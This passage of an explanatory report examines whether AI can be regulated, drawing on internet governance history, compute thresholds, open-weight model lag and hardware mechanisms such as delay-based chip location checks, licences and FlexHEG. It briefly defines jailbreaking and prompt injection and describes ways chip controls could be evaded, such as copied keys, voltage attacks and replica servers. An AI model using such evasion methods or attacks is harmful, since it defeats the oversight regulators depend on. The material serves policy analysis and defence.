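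Goldsmith could point out that a French court had influenced an American company, which had a French subsidiary and so something to lose. The case also bears out Lessig's prediction, because advertisers had paid for the technology that the judge then relied on. But Johnson and Post's concern about legitimacy still applied, because Americans lost access to auctions that were legal in their own country, even though the judge had only asked Yahoo to block visitors from France.

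Ben Laurie, another of the experts, soon complained publicly that anyone could easily get around the method he had described. He was right, and people still do so by routing their traffic through another country. But most people shopping for memorabilia won't bother, so a barrier that is 90 percent effective still achieves most of the law's purpose.

### Filters and accounts

Other governments filtered traffic themselves instead of waiting for a company to cooperate. A state can require the operators of its international links to drop packets going to listed addresses. It can also have the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into addresses, return false answers. China has built the most extensive filter of this kind. It works without identifying the sender, because it blocks traffic by destination or content.

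Filtering also shows what Clark means by breaking things. In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing to its own network that it was the best route to some of YouTube's addresses, then discarding the traffic that arrived. The announcement leaked to a larger provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost. Routers accepted the announcement because the routing system had no way to check whether a network was entitled to make it. In adding a border to a system without one, the government disrupted YouTube for people in other countries.

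The largest change came from accounts. Clark notes that nobody is in charge of the internet's roughly 77,000 separately run networks, but that a few powerful companies control the applications most people use. He partly blames himself. In 1995 an economist told him that the internet was really about routing money and that he had "screwed up the money routing protocols". Clark answered that he had not designed any, which was the economist's point. Companies such as Facebook filled that gap and grew rich.

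Companies also filled the gap in identity. To use their services, people supply a phone number, a payment card or a name, and log in from devices the company can recognise. IP packets still don't contain this information, but a government can often get it with one order to one company.

Such an order can lead to a user's imprisonment. In April 2004 a Chinese journalist, Shi Tao, used a Yahoo email account to send an American website a description of the government's instructions to the press about the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo had told a French judge four years earlier that it could not say which country its visitors were in, but its Hong Kong company gave the Chinese authorities the IP address used to access the account when the email was sent. The address led to the newspaper office where Shi worked, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

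Leaving identity out of the packet delayed state control and changed who exercised it. The decision still gives users some protection, because a person can open a connection without proving who they are, and a government usually has to involve a company, which may refuse, go to court or tell the public. But the designers did not decide which companies would hold information about users, or what those companies would be allowed to do with it.

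### Designing for continuing conflict

In 2002, Clark, Wroclawski and two other engineers drew a general lesson from this history in *Tussle in Cyberspace*. The parties who use and run the internet have conflicting interests, and each tries to bend the network in its own favour. For example, music fans want to share recordings that record companies want to protect, and people want private conversations that governments want to hear. The paper calls this process "the tussle" and argues that a designer who tries to settle it permanently will fail, because the losing side will work around the design or break it. It advises engineers to build systems in which the outcome can differ from place to place and change over time.

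One of their recommendations is to separate functions that people fight over from functions that everybody needs. Domain names are their example of a design that fails to do this. A domain name helps computers find a website and also serves as a company's brand, so a trademark dispute can disrupt access to the site. If engineers had used separate names for the two purposes, lawyers could have fought over the brand without affecting the address.

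On identity, Clark and colleagues look for a compromise in which people can act anonymously but find it hard to hide that they are doing so. Each receiver could then choose whether to accept anonymous visitors, so a discussion forum might admit them and a bank might refuse. An authority that wanted to find an anonymous speaker would still have to investigate. The internet of 1981 offered no common way to tell anonymous users from identified ones, while an identity layer would have forced everyone to give a name.

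A weakness of this advice is that somebody still has to decide how much variation the design will allow. A system that lets each country set its own rules suits a government that wants to jail journalists as well as one that wants to ban Nazi memorabilia. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that has commented on Clark's later work, concludes from it that designers can favor some outcomes but cannot eliminate social conflict. Even so, their influence can matter a great deal. Before geolocation, a website needed a special reason to treat French visitors differently, but doing so became the default once lists matching internet addresses to locations were on sale.

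### What carries over to AI

Clark sees the same pattern starting again, but is somewhat more hopeful this time. Governments began discussing rules for AI within a few years, whereas he thinks the conversation about the internet started 15 or 20 years late. He also thinks AI is less likely to end up with one dominant company. People had to join Facebook to reach each other there, but one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. Having several companies would help keep standards open to competition, but it would not necessarily make AI easier to oversee, because a regulator would have more companies to deal with.

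The clearest lesson is that if designers leave out a function that many people want, somebody will add it later, on terms that suit them. Clark believes people now need to work out how to identify AI agents and whom to sue when one does harm. The ARPANET's engineers left that question open for the much simpler programs of the 1970s.

The method that worked against Yahoo also works on a company that runs its model on its own servers. Such a company has accounts, payment records and assets, and it can change what it offers in one country without changing it elsewhere or redesigning the model. The American government used this method in June 2026 when it ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models.

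Everyone on the internet needs a provider to carry each packet, so a court always has someone it can order to act. This is why governments could add controls decades late without replacing IP. The comparison with AI fails when someone downloads a model and runs it at home, because that person needs no provider. If the model's designers leave out a control, an authority may have nowhere to add it later.

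The internet's designers also made their choice for everyone at once, because every network had to use the same packet format. AI has no equivalent layer, so each developer decides separately what its model will record and whom it will identify. No single company, careful or careless, determines whether the whole technology is regulable.

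## Which features of AI make it hard to regulate, and which of them are design choices?

Some obstacles to overseeing AI exist whatever a developer decides. Others come from the methods that companies currently use to build models, and a few are design choices that a company could reverse quickly. People who argue about whether AI can be regulated often treat all of these as one problem.

### Six obstacles

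Weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Holding the weights in memory to run the model takes 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. But people can rent chips by the hour, so this is a small barrier compared with the tens of thousands of chips needed for training. Weights can also leak quickly. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

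A model's behaviour is learned, which makes it hard to read or predict. An inspector can find the line of code that makes a bank's ordinary software refuse a loan, but an AI model has no such line, because nobody writes down the rules that training produces. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes C-Path, a program that learned to predict how breast cancer would progress. It found that the supportive tissue around the cancer cells was a better guide than the cells, contrary to medical opinion at the time. Developers want systems that find answers like this, so, as Scherer points out, they intend their systems to be unpredictable in general even when they don't intend a particular surprise.

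One model also has many uses. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI, compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on how it is used. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. Using a model to edit someone's photograph may be art if they agreed to it and harassment if they didn't, and an inspector can't tell which by examining the model. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel faced the same problem with enrichment plants in 1946.

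AI capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but Anderljung and colleagues list abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, and some of the effect is arithmetic. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that rises to about 60 percent. An evaluator who tracked single steps could have predicted this, but only after thinking of the task. Users also keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its release, such as asking it to reason step by step, which could make it much better at solving problems. A test before release therefore measures only the capabilities that evaluators knew how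 to bring out.

Developers need less compute to reach a given capability as researchers find more efficient training methods. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Finally, agents act across many systems. An agent that buys supplies for a warehouse might read an email, compare prices on three websites, and pay through a bank. If it pays a fraudster, each company involved has only part of the record. The European think tank interface adds in a policy brief that some harms appear only over time or at scale, so it can be hard to prove that an agent caused harm, let alone decide who should pay for it.

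### What works in a regulator's favour

Training a frontier model requires a large and growing amount of specialised hardware. The compute used for the largest training runs has increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the companies running the largest cloud data centres have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in March 2023. It also estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than capacity, so spare chips are hard to find.

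Few firms can afford to compete on these terms, and those that can are easy to identify. A regulator can inspect their buildings, read their accounts and attach conditions to chip sales, and engineers might be able to build some limits into the chips themselves. But as Scherer notes, rich firms have more influence over legislatures, agencies and courts.

These advantages also apply mainly to training frontier models. A regulator can't use them to learn what a finished model can do, and they help little with last year's capabilities once those have become cheap.

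### How two earlier lists have held up

Scherer, a lawyer, expected four features of AI development to make it hard to regulate. It was discreet, because it needed little visible infrastructure. It was diffuse, because people working on the same component could be far apart. His example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library to which nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes on one day in April 2015. Development was also discrete, meaning that people built components separately without planning how others would combine them, and opaque, because companies could keep a system's inner workings secret.

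Scherer also gave reasons to doubt his own list. Large companies were already investing heavily in AI, and Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build the strongest systems for many years.

That is close to what happened. Frontier training is no longer discreet, because 30,000 chips need a large facility that is hard to hide. It is also much less diffuse than Scherer feared, because one company usually controls the whole training run. But development can still be discreet and diffuse after a company publishes a model, because people anywhere can retrain it on a few rented chips. Scherer was right that components would be discrete, since an agent may well combine one firm's model with another's tools and a third's data.

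AI is even more opaque than he expected. He was mostly concerned about trade secrets and suggested that legislation could require companies to publish their code. But even if a company published its weights today, a regulator couldn't read the model's behaviour from them.

Seven years later, Anderljung and colleagues described three problems, with large language models in mind. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, it is difficult to stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and models proliferate through publication, theft or imitation. The second problem includes jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model complies despite its training to refuse, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. All three problems remain, though proliferation now seems faster than they estimated.

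*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adds two more problems: frontier risks are inherently difficult to assess, and developers do not follow best practice in managing them. A company could fix the second by reorganising itself, without any advance in computer science.

### What happens to a compute threshold

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could start by identifying frontier models by their training compute. They mentioned a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which perhaps no model had yet crossed. The release rule discussed earlier uses the same figure.

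If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *f* each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log *f* years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts *f* between roughly 2 and 6. The table shows what this range means for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations (about 30,000 chips) today, assuming the type of chip and length of the run stay the same.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough | Chips needed after four years |
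|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | About 1,900 |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | About 370 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | About 23 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate of how quickly training is becoming more efficient. It uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. A model of capability *C* scores σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent and α sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50 percent. The rates estimated with this scale are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

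The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which the researchers acknowledge is not really true. Some Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could therefore fall faster or slower than the average.

Even at the slow end of the range, a threshold fixed in law goes out of date. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in about two years with 10²⁵ operations and would not have to submit the new model for testing. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a company that trains with 10²⁶ operations today would be using 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. The rule would still cover every new frontier model, and a growing number of models well behind the frontier.

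A fixed threshold works reasonably well if lawmakers want someone to examine new capabilities when they first appear, but badly if they want to keep a specific capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, out of untested models.

Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would gradually extend to universities and small companies, and the regulator would no longer have only a few firms to watch. Anthropic's proposal to cover only very large developers with high AI revenue or research spending avoids this problem. But it would leave out a small firm that cheaply reproduced an old but dangerous capability.

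Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. They can let it do more computation each time it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count, or they can train it on another model's answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT, using sample answers from an OpenAI model. Under a rule that counted only the compute used in that final step, the total would have been close to zero.

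### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index combines many benchmarks using a method that Ho and colleagues developed. The gap has widened slightly since an earlier Epoch AI measurement, which found a lag of three months, or 7 points.

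The four-month gap is an average over many skills. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the gap on the index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. It also warns that the index tests models in a simple standard setup, whereas many developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software. The practical gap could therefore be different. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in an industry analysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that pushed Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

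In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. They were describing individual results, not an average across benchmarks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a regulator today should plan for the shorter one. If officials first see a dangerous capability in a closed model, they may have only a few months before someone publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. Most legislatures take longer than that to pass a bill. Anyone can modify published weights, so much then depends on whether safeguards can survive modification.

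The lag is short partly because training has become cheaper and partly because well-funded companies decided to publish the leading open-weight models. A government can find such companies and forbid publication within its territory, but the developers of GLM and Kimi are Chinese, so an American law would do little to stop them.

### Is AI beyond conventional regulation?

The economist Potts (2025), in *Governing Hyperobjects*, argues that AI as a whole can't be regulated in the usual way. He takes the word "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things like global warming that are so spread out in time and space that people encounter only parts of them. Potts says a regulator has to observe a system's output, compare it with a target and adjust the system, much as a thermostat does. To do this, the regulator must be outside the system and have a good model of how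 it works. He thinks neither is possible with AI, because it is entangled with everything people do and the only reliable way to learn what it will do is to let it run. He recommends governing it from within, using rules built into the technology, such as contracts that software carries out automatically.

Potts's example of a central bank, which he describes as a regulator that monitors inflation and adjusts interest rates, counts against his argument. A central bank is part of the economy it steers, its models are often wrong, and the economy is at least as spread out as AI. Central banks make mistakes, but they still influence inflation.

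Potts also accepts that people can locate and regulate any particular AI system. That is most of what lawmakers need, because a statute like California's SB 53 applies to specific companies and their models. His argument is more persuasive about harms that arise when many systems interact. In the 2010 "flash crash", which Scherer discusses, automated trading programs reacted to one another and disrupted the stock market within minutes. An inspector who checked each program separately could have missed the danger.

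Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, takes nearly the opposite view from Potts. Under American negligence law, people generally have to pay for harm only if it was foreseeable. If a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient dies, the developer could argue that nobody can foresee what a learned system will do. Abungu replies that opacity and unpredictability come from the developer's "abstraction choices".

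Abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related. An engineer designing a coffee machine considers water, beans and coffee, but not where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers define a goal and let training find whatever rules achieve it, without considering whether anyone can understand those rules. They could use written rules or decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), but usually don't because these are less accurate. On this view, autonomy is also a choice, since developers decide to reward a model for results and let it find its own methods. Abungu concludes that courts should treat it as foreseeable that an agent may injure someone, even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident.

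He considers the objection that companies are spending heavily on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He answers that they still put performance first and try to understand the model afterwards.

Abungu is more convincing about liability than about technology. A zoo that chooses to keep a tiger should pay if it hurts a visitor, even though the zoo did not make the tiger unpredictable. Opacity, however, is a design choice only if a readable system could do the same job. A hospital might well be able to schedule operations with written rules. But nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can hold a conversation or write good software, so for now a developer who wants those abilities has to accept a model that is hard to read.

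### Sorting the obstacles

The table sorts the six obstacles by their main source, and adds secrecy from Scherer's list.

| Obstacle | Main source | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights copy at almost no cost | Nature of software | Whether to publish them, and how well to guard them |
| One capability has good and bad uses | Nature of software | How broad a model to build, and whom to serve |
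| Learned behaviour is hard to read | Present methods | Whether a task needs a learned model at all |
| Capabilities appear unannounced | Present methods | How much to test, and how big a jump to make between models |
| Capabilities get cheaper | Present methods, which keep improving | Whether to publish more efficient methods |
| Agents act across many systems | Choice | Which tools and permissions an agent gets, and what it records |
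| Companies keep their systems secret | Choice | What to disclose, and to whom |

Some of these entries are debatable. A model's breadth is partly a design choice, since developers can build systems with only one use, such as chess programs. But no redesign could make the ability to find software flaws useful only to people who want to repair them. The falling cost of capabilities is the hardest entry to classify, because it depends on the work of thousands of researchers and no single developer could stop it.

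The obstacles that come from present methods could shrink if interpretability research succeeds, or grow if developers switch to methods that are harder to understand. A legislature can't order a scientific discovery, but it can forbid companies to use opaque models for certain decisions if it is willing to lose whatever those models do better.

Even when an obstacle to regulation is a design choice, one company may find it hard to remove. A developer that limits its agents' permissions may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, the kind of competition that Collingridge blamed for entrenchment. A law that binds all the competitors removes that disadvantage, at least within one country. Such a law could require every agent to keep a record of its actions, which would add some cost but still let developers sell the product. Requiring a complete explanation of every decision would amount to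 a ban, because present methods can't provide such explanations.

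## Can AI chips be built to report their location and enforce limits?

A few companies design and make nearly all the chips used for frontier training, so a control built into the chips would reach almost every large developer. Today's controls apply mostly at the point of sale. The United States restricts which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips, but sellers often have little idea where the chips go afterwards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

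Engineers have proposed chips that report their location, count their own computations, stop working without a renewed licence, or carry a second processor that enforces several kinds of rules. Companies already use an early form of location reporting. The other three proposals are still at the research stage.

### Location from signal delay

Satellite positioning doesn't work for this purpose. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake. The alternative relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

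1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip is at most 5 milliseconds, or 1,000 km, from the server. An evader might have a faster link than fibre, such as a chain of radio towers, so a cautious authority would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. That puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out Hainan and mainland China, which are more than 1,800 km away.

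Congestion, a roundabout cable route or slow signing can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, for example, the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum grows by 300 km. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Malaysia on a bad connection.

The proof also depends on the key never leaving the chip. If the owner could copy the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China, and the server would receive a correctly signed reply on time. The random number stops the owner from recording old replies and playing them back.

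In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that an evader could use private high-speed cables to disguise a chip's location. This could fool a server calibrated to ordinary internet delays, but not one that bases its distance limit on the speed of light in a vacuum. A compromised landmark server is a more serious problem, because whoever controls it can fake the timings. The method also can't locate a chip in a warehouse or shipping crate, because the chip has to be switched on and connected.

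None of this is expensive. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on the same earlier study by Brass and Aarne but puts the total at under $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the $2.4 billion Nvidia made from selling less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026.

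Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has its own software, Fleet Intelligence. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese account of a report in The Register, the software collects each chip's temperature, power use, configuration and network delay. It signs this data with a certificate that Nvidia puts in the chip during manufacture, then sends it to Nvidia's verification server.

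### Counting operations

A meter on the chip could count operations, so that enforcing a compute threshold would no longer depend on the developer's own logs. In one proposal, the chip has an allowance of operations, subtracts each one it performs, and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software), so they would be adequate for a cooperative company but not for one that wanted to cheat.

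The second design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can stop the circuits it guards. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is physically exposed. Ansari also doubts that such small blocks have room for protection against attackers who work out their secrets from the chip's power use. The third design puts the meter in a separate, sealed processor, which is the FlexHEG proposal described below.

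An authority can learn little about a training run from one chip's count of operations. If 30,000 chips share a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations, each performs about 3.3 × 10²¹. A chip that spent those months answering customers' questions could reach the same total. The authority would have to add up the counts from the right chips and verify that those chips had worked on the same model.

### Licences that run out

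Offline licensing lets a chip limit the usage it counts. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes the licence as a signed authorisation, containing a budget and an expiry date, that the chip can check without contacting a network.

The manufacturer writes the licensing authority's public key into memory that nobody can alter. To get a licence, the owner gets a fresh random number from the chip and sends it to the authority, by email or even by post. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence containing that number. The chip can check the signature with the public key but can't produce one itself. The chip then works until the licence's budget or time runs out. The chip generates each number only once, and no other chip generates the same one, so the owner can't reuse the licence or load it onto another chip.

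Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a three-month training run would take 25 years. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. That is some evidence that the basic method is practical, although Intel's customers have much less reason to attack it than a smuggler would.

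Licensing works better than location checks for chips that their owners keep offline. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, the location check shows only that it has stopped responding to the landmark servers, whereas a licensed chip slows down or stops when its licence runs out, wherever it is. But a licence that expires on a set date requires a clock that the owner can't tamper with, so one that allows a fixed number of operations may be safer. The main political objection is that whoever holds the private key could shut down another country's data centres.

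### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. All instructions and data pass through this guarantee processor, which checks them against a set of rules, encrypts the data and keeps a signed record. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds it, and if someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and may also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

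The guarantee processor is flexible because engineers can program it with different rules, whereas a simple meter only counts. It could enforce a compute limit or record digital fingerprints of the training data. It could also help prove that a chip did not do something. For example, if a chip can perform at most 100 units of work in a day, and the signed record accounts for 100 units of permitted work that day, the chip had no capacity left for a secret training run.

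Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", as Ansari quotes them, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They think a high standard of physical protection could take several years. Passing all of the chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip down, and the size of the slowdown could determine whether customers accept the design, but nobody has published an estimate of it. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker has to defeat only one device per chip.

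### How secure is secure enough?

The answer depends on who might attack the chip, and Ansari considers three kinds of attacker. A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can block many of those attacks. A well-funded group that has the chip could disturb the voltage while the chip checks its licence, using equipment that anyone can buy. A state laboratory could rewire the circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari sees a greater threat in a state inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

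Ansari concludes that the hardware should be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, but doesn't have to be unbreakable. The approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This standard is sensible for countries that have signed a treaty and admit inspectors, but much less useful for smuggled chips, because no inspector will examine them. Those chips would need tamper resistance, which is harder to build.

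### Twenty mechanisms, at different stages

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms, including the four above. The table lists a selection of them. Where a mechanism has versions at different stages, the table shows the most relevant one.

| Stage | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; power use; trade data | Physical inspection | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; refusing cloud access |
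| Near-term engineering | Software location checks; chip registries; customer identity checks | Attestation using existing commercial hardware | Comprehensive controls on chip production |
| Needs research | On-chip metering | Proof of training; FlexHEG | Off-switches in the chip; hardware licences |
| Speculative | | Training that starts only when several parties sign | Limits inside chips on linking them together |

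Most of the mechanisms that are ready either monitor computing or support ordinary administrative enforcement. An official can already inspect a building or tell a cloud company to drop a customer. A treaty between rivals would rely more on the mechanisms in the third row, because each side would want evidence that didn't depend on the other's officials.

Ansari based the ratings on published work, not new tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Researchers could also misjudge how quickly a well-funded company can move. Ansari rated software location checks as near-term, and seven months later Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips.

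The timetable for new hardware is harder to shorten. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If companies began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### The chips already in use

Building controls into new chips doesn't affect chips already in use. A software update can add location checks to chips that already contain a suitable key, such as the H100, but an owner who wants to avoid the checks can refuse to install it. Tamper-resistant metering and licensing generally need new circuits, which a software update can't add.

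The older chips will not wear out soon either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, 98 percent would still be in service after four years. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips already smuggled to China is about 22 times the 30,000 needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations, although the smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners.

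Chips without the controls would matter less at the frontier as the world's stock of AI compute grew. If that stock doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, the older chips would make up one-sixteenth of it after four years. But the compute needed to reach a given capability is also falling, so the older chips could be used to train more capable models each year. On-chip controls would therefore be more useful against a developer trying to build the next frontier model than against one trying to reproduce the last.

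### Checks that could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten ways that governments and companies could start verifying chip exports in about a year. They rate the effectiveness of paperwork checks as low, partly because people can forge documents. They rate video inspections as medium, since a company might show the inspector AI-generated video of a data centre. On-site inspections and delay-based location checks rate highly, but on-site inspections are intrusive and take a lot of work.

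Inspectors can also be deceived. US prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the smugglers used a hairdryer to remove labels. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such replicas could not have passed a cryptographic location check, because they would lack the chips' keys.

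Another of the ten methods is to pick a few chips at random and require their owner to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips and the authority picks 60, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one is missing. This needs no new hardware, but it does need a registry of each owner's chips and embassy staff who can spot a fake.

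Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, for example by using signal delay to monitor chips continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls with a small budget and outdated technology.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill dated 8 May 2025, would require such checks by law. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of them, Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

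The bill does not include the second idea. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off other measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study.

Lawmakers also loosened the requirement to check location. An amendment recorded in August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 on 26 March 2026 instead calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The Commerce Department would choose the method. The CBO (2026), Congress's budget office, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. A legal attestation is a formal statement by a company, whereas a cryptographic attestation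 is produced by a chip. On its own, a legal attestation would leave the authority relying on the company's word.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version of the bill with the original and finds that most of the deadlines are later. It is a blog post by a writer with no legal training.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
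| Rules on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must | Commerce may, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030, if ever. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits. An owner who knows the audit date could bring the missing chips back or borrow others.

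The bill gained support in November 2026, after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. Negotiators also included two other bills, on sales of chips and of chipmaking equipment.

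When Eastland's report appeared on 4 December, negotiators had not yet released the final text of the defence bill and Congress had not passed it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Her sources said the three bills had changed very little. She describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department could apparently still choose inspections instead of signals from the chip.

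### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account, published on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

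Foster is a co-sponsor describing a private conversation, so his word alone would not settle the matter. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says Nvidia had also called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It is also hard to argue that such a system is infeasible when Nvidia plans to require some customers to use one. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November the company announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were.

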